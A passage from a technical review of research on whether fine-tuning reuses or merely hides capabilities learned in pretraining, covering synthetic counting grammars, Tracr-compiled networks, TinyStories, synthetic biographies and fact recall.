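$$\mathrm{Read}_l(M(x)) = f(x_d),$$

where $\mathrm{Read}_l$ is a linear readout of that layer's activations. Under this definition, a network can possess a capability that never shows in its output. The definition covers only a limited range of inputs, just as an 8-bit adder can add only numbers that fit in eight bits.

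Fine-tuning may turn $f$ into $g \circ f$, which computes $f$ and then applies a function $g$ to the result. The capability $f$ is strongly relevant to the task if $g \circ f$ is correct on the whole distribution from which the fine-tuning sample came, and weakly relevant if it is correct on every example in the sample but not on the whole distribution. For continuing a film review in the same tone, recognising sentiment is strongly relevant, while spotting words like "not" is only weakly relevant, because "not bad" is praise. When a capability is weakly relevant, $g$ is the wrapper, and Jain and colleagues often found that a few components in the later half of the network carried it out.

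### The counting task

The grammar's rules are adapted from Allen-Zhu and Li's, and its text consists of the letters a, b and c. Each training example has tokens for the task and the letter in question, followed by a stretch of 250 letters and then the answer. The five tasks include counting a letter in the last 40 positions and finding the position of its sixth occurrence. The networks had six layers and about 3 million parameters, and the researchers pretrained them by next-token prediction for up to 200,000 steps on freshly generated data.

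Each pretraining question was about b with probability 0.001, 0.1 or 0.3, and most of the others were about a. The main experiment fine-tuned each network for 10,000 steps on counting b's only. Jain and colleagues inserted letters into the fine-tuning strings so that b occurred exactly one more time than a in 0, 50, 80 or 100% of them. They mainly used learning rates of $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-6}$, with further runs at $10^{-4}$. The learning rate in pretraining had peaked at $10^{-3}$.

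Suppose a network has to count the b's in the last 40 letters, but instead it counts the a's and adds one. With four a's and five b's, it answers five, which is correct. With four a's and seven b's, it still answers five, which is wrong. If every fine-tuning string has exactly one more b than a's in those 40 letters, this shortcut always gives the same answer as counting the b's. The shortcut fails on every string without that pattern, so those strings can be used to tell the two methods apart.

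With b at 0.001, the pretrained networks had rarely seen questions about b. They counted a's perfectly but answered only 27.1% of questions about b correctly, so counting b's was a new task for them. Counting a's is at best weakly relevant to this task, since it helps only on strings with the pattern. A network should therefore learn the shortcut when all the strings have the pattern, and should have to learn to count b's when few or none do. With b at 0.1 or 0.3, the networks already counted b's with 99.9% accuracy, so they had a strongly relevant capability and $g$ did not need to change anything.

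To predict which case applies, a researcher needs to know the length of pretraining as well as the probabilities used to generate the data. With the probability of b set to 0.1, a network answered 15.8% of questions about b correctly after 50,000 steps of pretraining and 99.9% after 200,000.

### When the networks took the shortcut

The table shows accuracy in percent on strings without the pattern, after 200,000 steps of pretraining and 10,000 steps of fine-tuning at a learning rate of $10^{-5}$. The first number in each cell is for counting b's, the new task, and the second is for counting a's, the old one.

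| Fine-tuning strings with one extra b | b at 0.001 | b at 0.1 | b at 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.8 / 10.2 | 99.9 / 85.3 | 100 / 97.5 |
| 50% | 98.1 / 11.6 | 99.9 / 67.2 | 100 / 94.1 |
| 80% | 85.7 / 6.6 | 99.4 / 34.6 | 100 / 87.4 |
| 100% | 0 / 17.5 | 3.6 / 13.5 | 19.6 / 41.2 |

The column for b at 0.001 fits the forecast. When all the fine-tuning strings had the pattern, the network scored 100% on new strings with it and 0% on strings without it, as it would if it were adding one to the number of a's. When some strings lacked the pattern, the network learned to count b's. Either way, it mostly stopped counting a's correctly when asked to. In the other two columns, networks pretrained on both counts kept much more of the old behaviour, unless every fine-tuning string had the pattern.

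In the bottom row, networks that could already count b's almost perfectly lost the ability when every fine-tuning string had the pattern, a result that relevance does not predict. On strings without the pattern, they still scored 58.3% (b at 0.1) and 90.1% (b at 0.3) after 1,000 steps, but only 3.6% and 19.6% by step 10,000. The inserted letters may explain this decline. Networks fine-tuned only on strings without the pattern scored 87.3% and 95.4% on strings with it, so ordinary counting was imperfect on these slightly unusual strings and the shortcut could still lower the loss. Networks kept the strongly relevant capability only when the fine-tuning data included cases where the shortcut failed.

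### The old count inside the fine-tuned networks

Accuracy on a's might have fallen because fine-tuning destroyed the old mechanism, or only because the mechanism's result no longer reached the output. Jain and colleagues first tried to remove the wrapper by pruning. They used gradients to estimate which neurons most impaired the counting of a's, then deleted those neurons by setting their weights to zero. After fine-tuning at a low learning rate on data with the pattern, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored good performance on a's, and accuracy on b's fell correspondingly. The procedure favours recovery because it selects neurons using correct answers to the old task. But deleting a few neurons could hardly create the ability to count, so the mechanism must have survived.

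They also trained linear probes on the residual stream after each of the six layers. In most conditions, the probes predicted the number of a's about as accurately as in the pretrained network, and accuracy rose similarly from layer to layer. Accuracy dropped when b had been rare in pretraining and they used the higher of the two learning rates.

For the third test, Jain and colleagues introduced reverse fine-tuning, in which they took networks that had learned to count b's and trained them to count a's again. Networks with a strongly relevant capability recovered in roughly 100 to 1,000 steps, and those with a weakly relevant one in about 3,000. A baseline network that had learned to count b's in pretraining and was then fine-tuned to count a's needed 4,500 steps, and learned the task only at the higher learning rate. Recovery was about as quick when the researchers had deliberately trained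 a network to answer questions about a's with the number of b's.

The most direct evidence that the old mechanism survived is that the fine-tuned network still used it without further training. In a separate experiment, three task tokens all meant "count", but two of them appeared in pretraining only with questions about a. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned the network to count b's using the third token. It then failed to count a's with that token but counted them perfectly with either of the others, provided that questions about b had been common enough in pretraining. The researchers compare this to jailbreaking, where an unusual prompt draws out behaviour that later training had suppressed.

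### A counting mechanism written by hand

In all these experiments, the researchers had to infer the pretrained mechanism. To start from a known mechanism, they used Tracr, which compiles short programs into transformer weights. Their first program counts a's and compiles to a three-layer network whose attention visibly goes to the a's.

The results of fine-tuning it to count b's depended on the learning rate. These rates are not comparable with those above because these networks used a different optimiser. At $10^{-3}$, the network kept attending to the a's and answered only 27.2% of strings without the pattern correctly. At $10^{-2}$, it attended to both letters and reached 98.8%, and reverse fine-tuning could restore its ability to count a's even with very small steps. After fine-tuning at $10^{-1}$, that ability did not come back. When the fine-tuning data included the pattern and the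 learning rate was moderate, the wrapper was sometimes so small that deleting a single weight raised accuracy on a's by more than 60 percentage points.

A second program sorts the letters of a string in its first layer and reads off the fifth largest in its third. The fine-tuning task was to output the letter at a different rank, so the network could keep the sorting and change only which letter it read off. It did this at a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and reached 91.1% accuracy. At $10^{-3}$ and $10^{-2}$, fine-tuning damaged the sorting, and accuracy was 28.5% and 52.6%. At $10^{-1}$, fine-tuning also damaged the sorting, but accuracy was 99.3%, so the network had presumably found another method. The network and task were the same in every case, so a forecast of reuse has to specify the learning rate as well as the task.

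### Stories with and without twists

Jain and colleagues also tried the approach on TinyStories, a collection of English children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. In the version they used, each story comes with instructions listing features such as dialogue, foreshadowing or a twist. They pretrained models with 91 million parameters on these stories, then fine-tuned them in three ways to stop writing twists. The first method removed all stories with twists from the fine-tuning data. The second also put the instruction to include a twist in front of stories that had none. The third removed the stories with twists, then replaced the word "foreshadowing" in the instructions with "twist".

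They then fine-tuned the models on stories with twists and checked the output with a classifier that was 92% accurate on held-out stories. The control model had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. The table gives the percentage of generated stories with a twist, for models fine-tuned at the higher of two learning rates.

| Model | Start | 30 steps | 300 steps | 3,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
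| Filtering only | 44 | 81 | 81 | 82 |
| Filtering and misleading instructions | 12 | 56 | 69 | 75 |
| Filtering and swapped features | 31 | 88 | 50 | 75 |
| No twists in pretraining | 12 | 31 | 44 | 81 |

The second and fourth rows are the fairest comparison because both models started at 12%. The model that had previously written twists recovered much faster, although the control had caught up by step 3,000. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of one sixteenth, which suggests that each comes from only about 16 stories, so small differences mean little. The loss on stories with twists is more reliable evidence. In the fine-tuned models, it fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level the control never reached. Probes could still detect twists from the fine-tuned models' activations, though somewhat less well after fine-tuning at the higher rate.

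### How far the claim holds

Jain and colleagues restrict their claim to further training on a smaller dataset, at a learning rate often 10 to 1,000 times lower than in pretraining. Under this definition, old mechanisms are likely to survive because small steps keep the weights close to their starting point. Sometimes they survived because the network had learned little new. At a rate of $10^{-6}$, with b rare in pretraining and no pattern in the fine-tuning data, the network counted b's correctly only 51.8% of the time after 10,000 steps. At $10^{-4}$, it reached 99.4% within 1,000 steps, but this rate also damaged the readable count of a's, especially in networks that had rarely seen questions about b. The duration of fine-tuning also matters. In a later study of a related grammar, *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that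 representations of suppressed behaviour eventually drift away, long after the behaviour has gone.

Fast relearning is also weaker evidence than it seems, because networks can quickly learn skills they never had. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) trained networks on records of chess games but excluded every reply to a check from the loss, so the networks received these moves as input but were never trained to predict them. When the moves were put back into the loss, networks at their best checkpoints needed at most 0.10 to 0.78% of the tokens required to reach the same skill from random weights (3.1 to 7.5% including a short stage that restored the optimiser's state). A control rule, which replaced each correct move with a fixed but arbitrary one, was as hard to learn from scratch as the real rule, but the chess networks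 needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens to learn it as to learn the real rule. They had evidently learned much of what they needed for answering checks from the rest of the game.

A comparison with training from scratch therefore can't show that an old mechanism survived. The comparison should be with a network that had equivalent general training but never learned the skill. Jain and colleagues' baselines for counting and for twists are roughly of this kind, which makes their results more credible than relearning speed alone would. But for weakly relevant capabilities the difference is between 3,000 steps and 4,500, a modest advantage for a mechanism that supposedly survived almost intact.

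Later experiments have refined the control. *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026) compared facts a model had learned and lost with facts it had been shown equally often but had never learned. The model learned the lost facts faster in all three runs. Practice at answering a particular question might explain this, so the experiment included questions for which the model had learned a wrong answer. These gave no advantage, so the benefit came from having learned the right answer. In *Lost but not erased* (2026), speech models whose training had switched from one language to another relearned the first language in 14.3% fewer steps than models never trained on it needed to learn it. Swapping layers between the two kinds of model showed that the advantage came from the earliest layers. Jain and colleagues could have used the same method to locate what made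 relearning faster in their counting networks.

### Counting as an idealised capability

The definition of a capability fits counting unusually well. Each string has one correct answer, and attention can compute it easily. A head that attends equally to the last 40 letters carries the proportions of all three letters, and since the counts add up to 40, any two determine the third. A network with such a head would already have most of what it needs to count b's, even if it had almost never answered a question about them. The task would then be only partly new, because the network would mainly have to learn to connect existing information to its output.

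Counting also does not depend on the grammar's hidden tree, because a letter count is the same however the letters group into phrases. The networks had reason to learn something about the tree to predict the strings, but the experiment tests only whether fine-tuning reuses a counting mechanism. It does not test whether fine-tuning would reuse a parser of the kind that Allen-Zhu and Li looked for.

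Jain and colleagues say they don't expect all of a pretrained model's capabilities to fit their definition so neatly. In TinyStories, the probes test whether a model can recognise a twist. Writing a twist presumably requires that ability, but it also requires inventing one, and a story has no single correct twist for a function to compute. Successful probing after fine-tuning is therefore much weaker evidence that story-writing has survived than that counting has.

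Results from larger pretrained models are mixed. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied how models keep track of entities described in a text. Patching activations from one model into another showed that the original and fine-tuned models tracked entities in roughly the same way, and that the fine-tuned models did better mainly because they handled information about position better. Of these results, this is the closest to reuse in the strict sense. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) cites a study of direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. In that study, the training bypassed a pretrained ability but left it in place.

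In *Navigating by Old Maps*, by contrast, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the important components changed substantially during fine-tuning, even on a task of choosing "he" or "she" where accuracy was above 85% from the start. Attention components shifted much more than MLP components. They fine-tuned the language models Mistral-7B and LLaMA3-8B and repeatedly measured the causal effect of each connection between components on the answer. They then summed the changes in these effects to get a distance between the model's circuits before and after fine-tuning.

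This doesn't directly contradict the counting experiment, because a network could compute the same count with different heads. The capability would then survive under Jain and colleagues' definition even though the circuit had changed, but the change would undermine any forecast that names particular components. Some of the apparent change may also come from the measurement, since Li and Subramani found that two methods can pick very different components for the same task in the same model.

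### Forecasting from the weights of a larger model

In *Beyond Static Interpretability*, Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), who had helped write *Navigating by Old Maps*, forecast which components would matter after fine-tuning. They worked mainly with Mistral-7B, whose data-generating process is unknown. They argue that examining the original model can mislead when the task is new, because the mechanism for the task does not exist yet.

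Their method begins with a tiny trial run, which fine-tunes the model once on 1% of the data at 1% of the usual learning rate. This changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta + \Delta\theta$ and gives a direction of change. Let $E_a(\theta)$ be the estimated effect on the answer of replacing component $a$'s activation with its value on an altered input, and let $S_a(\theta)$ be the gradient of that effect with respect to the weights. The forecast for the fully fine-tuned model is

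$$E_a(\theta^*) \approx E_a(\theta) + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[S_a(\theta) + S_a(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\right] \cdot K\Delta\theta.$$

The number $K$ determines how far to extend the trial step. The formula resembles estimating how far a car will travel by averaging its starting speed and its expected final speed. Chen, Zhu and Wang average the result over ten values of $K$ and rank the components by their predicted effect.

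On four tasks, the 50 components that the forecast ranked highest included 28 to 36% of the 50 that mattered most in a fully fine-tuned model, counting both whole weight matrices and individual neurons. Ranking by the original weights identified 18 to 26%. The rankings of weight matrices have more than 2,000 entries, so the overlap expected by chance is less than 2.5%. The forecast is clearly informative, but it misses about two thirds of the components it is meant to find.

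It also depends on information that someone making a true forecast would not have. Chen, Zhu and Wang chose the range of $K$ for each task by comparing the results with the fully fine-tuned model. Values between 10 and 80 worked best for tasks on which the original model scored near zero, while tasks it could already do needed values below 10. This pattern might let someone choose $K$ for a new task from the model's initial accuracy. The researchers also trained a small network to predict $K$, but its training also used overlap with fully fine-tuned models.

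The rankings are still useful in practice. When they determined how freely each component could change during fine-tuning, Mistral-7B reached 100% on arithmetic questions with two- to five-digit numbers, compared with 83.5% for rankings from the original weights and 76.4% for random ones. Rankings from the trial run without extrapolation gave 99.6%, so most of the benefit on these questions came from the small trial run. Extrapolation helped more on harder arithmetic.

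If b was rare in pretraining and every string in the counting experiment's fine-tuning set has one more b than a's, a researcher can predict that the network will add one to the number of a's instead of counting the b's. Given four a's and seven b's, it would then answer five. A ranking of components by importance doesn't support this prediction, because it doesn't show which of the two methods the important components use.

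## Synthetic biographies: which stored facts fine-tuning can bring out

Unlike counting the letters in a string, answering "Where was Anya born?" requires a fact the network stored earlier. In their 2023 paper, Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li used fictional biographies to study when fine-tuning can bring out such facts. They found that a network could memorise every biography and still be almost unable to answer questions about the people in them.

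### The bioS corpus and the test

The main corpus, bioS, describes 100,000 people. Each has a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A program draws the first five independently and at random from 67,200 dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The work city is always the city where the employer has its headquarters. The program writes one sentence for each attribute, picking the wording from about 50 templates.

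In the basic version, each person has one biography. The attributes always come in the order listed above, and the name appears only in the first sentence. Other versions give each person several differently worded biographies, shuffle the sentences, or replace every pronoun with the full name.

Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a network the size of the smallest GPT-2 from scratch on everyone's biographies. They then fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?", and asked the same questions about the other half. Because the program draws the attributes independently, the fine-tuning answers give no information about the held-out people. Guessing helps only for the work city, where New York is right 13.7% of the time. High accuracy on the held-out people therefore shows that the network is reusing facts it stored in pretraining.

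With one biography per person, the network correctly answered 9.7% of the questions about held-out people, and its accuracy rose to 96.6% with five reworded and reordered biographies per person.

The network scored low even though it had memorised the biographies well. On the biographies themselves, it predicted the first token of each attribute with over 99% accuracy. After full fine-tuning, it also answered almost every question about the people in the fine-tuning data. A network more than five times as large, trained on each biography 1,350 times, failed in the same way. Fine-tuning had not simply overwritten the facts either. When Allen-Zhu and Li used LoRA, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains small additions to some of them, accuracy on held-out people improved only slightly.

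### What the network uses to predict an attribute

The explanation is that a network can learn to predict an attribute from the attributes before it instead of from the name. A basic biography gives the birth date and birth city before the university. These allow 13.44 million combinations, so fewer than 1% of the 100,000 people share both with anyone else. The network can therefore ignore the name, predict the university from the date and city, and have just as low a loss. A question supplies only the name, so a network that learned this shortcut lacks the information it needs to answer. The shortcut isn't available for the birth date, which comes directly after the name, and fine-tuning brought out that attribute best, for 33% of held-out people.

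Allen-Zhu and Li tested this account with two linear probes on the last layer of the pretrained network, each combined with a small trainable adjustment to the layer that turns tokens into vectors. The first probe is trained to predict all six attributes from the activations just before each attribute in a biography. If the network links the employer to the name, the probe should predict the employer before the biography has mentioned any attribute. The table compares this probe's results with those of fine-tuning, in percent. The last column averages over all six attributes.

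| Biographies of each person | Employer readable before the first attribute | Questions answered after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | about 2 | 9.7 |
| One, in a random order | 21.4 | 4.4 |
| Five wordings, standard order | 5.5 | 41 |
| One wording, five random orders | 97.0 | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 99.9 | 96.6 |

The 21.4% in the second row is less impressive than it looks. In a sixth of the shuffled biographies, the employer is the first attribute, so the probe is reading the position where the network is about to output it. With only one biography per person, the preceding text still identifies the person, whatever the order of the attributes.

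The third and fourth rows show that order matters more than wording. Rewording a biography five times leaves the same date and city before the university, so the shortcut still works. With five random orders, a given attribute comes first at least once for about 60% of people, and in those cases the model can predict it only from the name and the words of that sentence. Only linking the attribute to the name works in every order.

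The second probe receives only the person's name. Its accuracy closely tracked question-answering accuracy across the corpora, so probing the pretrained network could predict what fine-tuning would bring out. Neither probe intervenes on the network. The stronger causal evidence comes from comparing the training runs, because Allen-Zhu and Li changed only the text and kept the architecture and training settings the same.

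A network trained to fill in masked words learned a related shortcut. It could predict "Bellevue" from the "WA" next to it without linking either to a person. After fine-tuning, it did well only on birth dates and majors, which consist mostly of single words or of words that don't predict one another.

Including questions in pretraining also solved the problem. When Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a network on all the basic biographies together with questions about half of the people, it answered 86.6% of the questions about the other half. Accuracy rose first on the questions in the training data, then on the biographies of the same people, later on the other half's biographies, and last on questions about them. Each question links a name directly to an attribute, so the network probably learned a way of storing facts from the questions and then applied it to the remaining biographies. The main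 runs used four question entries for every biography, a far higher share than in ordinary pretraining data.

### Varied biographies of other people

How a network stores a fact about one person can also depend on how the corpus describes others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and reordered biographies, to a corpus that still had only one biography for each of the original people. They fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities. Accuracy on the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their own biographies had not changed. In a second corpus, whose biographies a Llama model wrote in freer prose, accuracy rose from 10.0% to 76.3%. The probes showed that the network now linked the original people's attributes more directly to their names. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead of celebrities didn't help.

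A fact's wording alone is therefore not enough to predict whether fine-tuning can extract it, because the rest of the corpus also matters if it is similar enough in form.

In *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, Xu and Chen (2025) explain mathematically how such transfer could work. In their model, pretraining stores an answer under a combination of a subject and a relation phrase, such as "was born in" or "hails from". Frequent facts appear with several phrases and rare facts with only one. A question contains the subject and a format token but no relation phrase. Fine-tuning on frequent facts teaches the network to use the format token in place of the phrases it stored those facts under. If a rare fact was stored under one of those phrases, the network can then retrieve it too. Fine-tuning therefore has to cover enough of the phrases, but not every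 fact. Experiments with GPT-2 and a Llama model supported the predicted trends.

This can't be the whole explanation for bioS. With about 50 wordings per attribute and 50,000 people in the fine-tuning data, even the basic corpus would have complete coverage, yet accuracy was 9.7%. The model leaves out the apparent problem in bioS, the use of earlier attributes as a shortcut, because each of its pretraining sentences contains a single fact. It also has only one layer, no information about word order and a fixed second MLP matrix.

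Experiments on existing language models also suggest that a single wording does not by itself prevent fine-tuning from bringing out a fact. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models first memorised facts through an arbitrary key token and then trained on 50 of the memorised facts per relation with a meaningful prompt. They could then retrieve 50 held-out facts per relation, including with prompts they had not trained on. These models had already learned from large amounts of ordinary text, which may have helped in the same way as the celebrity biographies. Both results fit the view that the preceding attributes hinder extraction in bioS more than the lack of paraphrases does.

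### Facts a network can recall but not work with

If a network can retrieve someone's birth month, it should be easy to train it to classify the month as even or odd. In Jain and colleagues' terms, retrieval is the capability $f$, and fine-tuning only has to add a function $g$ that sorts the twelve months into two groups. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this in Part 3.2 of the series. Their networks, pretrained on five reworded and reordered biographies per person, could retrieve nearly every birth date and 98% of majors. They fine-tuned these networks to classify and compare birth dates and majors. For the tasks about majors, they gave each of the 100 majors an arbitrary score from 0 to 99.

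In some runs, half of the fine-tuning examples stated the relevant attribute before the answer, such as "October" before "Yes". The table shows percent accuracy on held-out people after fine-tuning on examples about 50,000 others. The third column is for networks fine-tuned only on examples without the written attribute, and the fourth is for networks that wrote the attribute before answering.

| Task | Guessing | Answering directly | Writing the attribute first |
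|---|---|---|---|
| Is the birth month even? | 50.0 | 95.3 | 99.5 |
| Which of two people has the later birth month? | 54.2 | 85.6 | 99.0 |
| Major's score, modulo 5 | 20.0 | 31.6 | 99.3 |
| Which of two majors has the higher score? | 50.5 | 53.9 | 99.6 |
| Difference between two majors' scores | 1.0 | 1.1 | 98.4 |

The networks learned to classify months directly, but very inefficiently. After fine-tuning on 10,000 people, accuracy was 75.9%, although there are only twelve months to classify. For comparing majors, even 2.5 million examples barely improved on guessing. Training on examples with the attributes written out hardly helped the network answer without them later, and fine-tuning it first to retrieve the attribute hardly helped either.

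So fine-tuning could build on the stored fact when the network wrote the attribute before answering, and nearly all the remaining errors came from writing the wrong attribute. But fine-tuning mostly failed to connect the fact to a simple new function when the network had to answer immediately. This failure would be hard to predict from the data or the probes because, judging by either, the attribute is available as soon as the network has read the name.

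Other failures in Part 3.2 do follow from the order of the pretraining text. A network could give someone's full birth date but often not the year alone. In the biographies, the year always came after the month and the day, so the network never had to predict it from the name alone. When the employer always came before the work city in pretraining, the network could name the employer and then the city, but accuracy fell sharply when it had to name the city first.

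Allen-Zhu and Li tested reverse search by giving the network all six attributes and asking only for the person's first name. Accuracy was close to zero, even when pretraining included such questions about other people. It improved only when the biographies themselves put some attributes before the name. Knowing how the data was generated is enough to predict this result, because a corpus in which the name always comes first doesn't train the network to predict names from attributes. GPT-4 had a similar asymmetry in 2023. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, it produced the next one 65.9% of the time and the previous one 0.8% of the time, though nobody outside OpenAI can check what its training data contained.

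Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, looked inside networks for the cause of a related failure. They fine-tuned Qwen and Llama models on new facts, then asked two-step questions that required combining two of these facts. For example, a model might learn that a certain gene is active in embryos and that a certain drug targets this gene, then be asked to name the drug that targets a gene active in embryos. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen model recalled 99.7% of the biomedical facts it had learned but answered only 11.4% of the two-step questions correctly.

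Dai and colleagues then copied the activation for the entity in the question from one layer into another layer of the same model. With the best choice of layers, accuracy on the two-step questions rose to 54.2%. Across six models and two subject areas, accuracy rose by a factor of 2.2 to 6.2. The copying adds no outside information, so the models must have stored something useful at layers where later computation couldn't use it.

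These figures are upper limits, because Dai and colleagues chose the layers by checking which ones produced correct answers. Their training method is more convincing because it uses one fixed pair of layers for each model. During fine-tuning, it pushes the entity's middle-layer activation towards its deeper-layer activation, which nearly doubled two-step accuracy on Qwen2.5.

The trouble with majors and months might also arise partly because the facts become available too late in the network. That can't be the whole explanation, because the networks in Part 3.2 easily learned to give a birth month as a number, and a linear readout that can tell twelve months apart could normally also sort them into two groups. A yes-or-no answer carries less information about the month, which may make memorising the answers for individual people easier than learning the general rule during fine-tuning.

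### How new facts hide old ones

All these tests measure what fine-tuning can extract, but fine-tuning can also make facts harder to retrieve. Palit, Draye and colleagues showed this with synthetic biographies in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (October 2026). They split each attribute's possible values into two halves and created two groups of 2,000 people, giving group A values from the first half and group B values from the second. After a small transformer had learned both groups perfectly, they fine-tuned it on 500 new people whose attributes all came from B's half, without showing it any of the old biographies again.

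Recall of B's facts hardly changed at first. Recall of A's facts fell to 12% within about 50 steps, partly recovered as the network learned the new people, and then declined slowly, to 29% after 1,200 steps. When the new people's attributes came from both halves, recall of both A's and B's facts declined slowly, without a sudden collapse.

The recovery shows that the network still held many of A's facts while failing to produce them. When its accuracy on A's facts was lowest, it ranked the correct answer first among the values in A's half for 86% of them. It was ranking values from the other half above the correct answers.

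A small mathematical model explains why. It represents the question about fact $i$ as a vector, or key,

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the part that all questions have in common, $e_i$ is the part specific to one fact, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. In the biographies, the common part comes from shared phrasing such as "The hometown of". The model multiplies the key by a weight matrix to get a hidden vector $h_i$, rescales this vector to a fixed length and decodes it into an answer. While the model learns new facts, the hidden vector of an old fact $a$ changes at a rate of approximately

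$$\dot h_a = -\alpha\,\bar\delta,$$

where $\bar\delta$ is the average error gradient over the new facts. The right-hand side is the same for every old fact, so all their hidden vectors move together. If the new answers all lie in one half of the vocabulary, the errors point in a common direction, and the shift favours that half for every question.

The rescaling explains the recovery. Because each vector has a fixed length, the fact-specific part shrinks as the common part grows. At first this lowers the loss, since the fact-specific parts of the new questions lead to wrong answers. Once the model has learned the right answers, the large common part weakens the signal for them, so training reduces it again for new and old facts alike. Smaller changes specific to each old fact keep accumulating and cause the slow decline.

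Palit and colleagues checked this explanation in the transformer by subtracting the average change in its output scores across A's facts. The collapse disappeared, leaving only the slow decline. They also restored one group of weights at a time to its values before fine-tuning. In a transformer without MLP blocks, restoring the value and output weights of attention, which determine what a head writes into the residual stream, removed 84% of the shift. Restoring the query and key weights, which determine where a head attends, removed 11%. In a version with MLP blocks, the MLPs and the attention value and output weights each accounted for about half. Fine-tuning had mainly changed what the network added to the residual stream for each fact, and had barely changed which tokens it attended to.

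They then tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model pretrained on ordinary text, which began with 87% accuracy on 422 facts. Fine-tuning on invented people lowered this to 28% after 80 steps, and it recovered to 38% by 400 steps. Removing the single largest direction of change from every weight matrix in the transformer blocks raised accuracy on the old facts to 77% at step 80 and 70% at step 400, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. The edit at step 400 also lowered recall of the new facts from 90% to 40%. However, once the model had partly learned the new facts, the edited version recalled more old facts than the unedited one had at the same accuracy on new facts, so the edit didn't simply undo the training.

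When the new facts concerned real products and their manufacturers, recall of the old facts never recovered on its own. Palit and colleagues suggest that the type of product partly predicts the manufacturer, so the common shift stays useful and training does not reverse it. The invented people and the real products also differ in other ways, and the test used only one pretrained model.

The most useful result for forecasting is that the overlap between old and new answers largely determines whether facts become hidden quickly or wear away slowly. A researcher who wrote both corpora knows this overlap in advance. As with the suppressed grammar rules that Luo and colleagues studied, the sharp loss of accuracy was not evidence of replacement. The common shift resembles a wrapper but is spread over many weights. This shift probably can't explain the 9.7% in bioS, where the fine-tuning answers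 came from the same pools as everyone else's.

### Recall through a relation inferred from examples

Each question in bioS names the attribute to recall. In other prompts, the network must infer the type of attribute from examples, as in "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", where the right continuation is "Greece". *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora et al., 2026) studied whether a network can answer such prompts after learning the facts from ordinary descriptions. Its artificial corpus had 256 subjects with eight types of attribute. Each pretraining sequence described one subject, and the statistics of the 80 filler tokens before each attribute indicated its type.

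After pretraining, a two-layer transformer could complete these descriptions but scored close to zero on prompts made of pairs. Fine-tuning on pairs for half of the subjects enabled it to answer for the other half too. Fine-tuning also worked when one to five filler tokens separated each subject from its attribute. Such short filler contains little information about the type of attribute, so the network had to infer the type from the earlier examples. It could then do the same without filler.

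To see how, Vasudeva and colleagues used a simpler network with one layer of attention and no MLP, and added a relation token, such as one for "country", to the pretraining text. After pretraining, two heads together produced a fact. The relation head attended to the relation token and raised the scores of all attributes of that type, here all countries. The subject head attended to "Parthenon" and lowered the scores of every attribute that doesn't belong to the Parthenon, leaving only "Greece" with a high score.

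After fine-tuning, the subject head worked as before. The relation head now attended to the attributes in the examples, "Canada" and "Italy", and again raised the scores of all countries. Vasudeva and colleagues also proved that one or two gradient steps on each relevant matrix can produce this change, starting from an idealised version of the pretrained weights. The matrix that holds the facts about each subject needs no update, so the fine-tuned network reuses the stored facts and changes how it selects among them.

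This shows reuse more clearly than bioS does, but in a very simple network. The proof assumes that fine-tuning includes every possible attribute value, though not every subject. The experimental evidence is that the heads' attention and outputs match the theory. However, a different random seed can lead to a different mechanism, in which the subject head raises the right attributes instead of lowering the wrong ones.

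Transfer also depended on the quality of the pretrained mechanism. Networks pretrained on 256 and on 2,048 subjects both recalled their facts perfectly, but with 2,048 subjects the heads matched the theoretical roles less closely, and fine-tuning on 32 subjects transferred less well to the others. As with the basic bioS biographies, perfect recall in the pretraining format did not guarantee that fine-tuning could use the facts elsewhere.

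*Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (Huang, Nichani and colleagues, May 2026) examines a harder version in which different relations share the same answers. New York might be one person's birthplace and another's workplace, so the answer "New York" doesn't reveal the relation. The network has to use its stored facts twice, first to find the relation that connects the example pairs and then to apply it to the new subject.

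The one-layer transformer has a hand-built MLP that stores the facts. Given the sum of the vectors for any two parts of a fact (subject, relation and answer), the MLP returns the third. Fine-tuning changed only the attention weights and left the MLP frozen. If the examples are "Jack, Boston" and "Alice, New York" and attention weights the four words equally, the MLP receives the same sum as it would for "Jack, New York" and "Alice, Boston", so its output can't distinguish the correct relation from one that swaps the answers. Fine-tuning solved this by giving the two words within a pair equal weight and one pair more weight than the other.

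Eight training prompts were often enough for high accuracy. Huang and colleagues proved that the number required grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of stored facts. This is plausible if fine-tuning only has to learn where to find facts the network already stores. But the network also had to be trained to output the relation before the answer. Without that intermediate step, which resembles the written attributes in Part 3.2, this design can't exceed one third accuracy.

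Because Huang and colleagues froze the MLP, any success had to come from reusing the facts stored in it. In further runs they pretrained the MLP instead of constructing it, and the same attention pattern appeared, but they again froze the MLP before fine-tuning. Their experiments therefore show that a few examples can teach a network to use a fixed store of facts, but not whether fine-tuning would leave those facts intact if it could change the MLP.

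## Deleting rules from a known grammar: behaviour changes before representations

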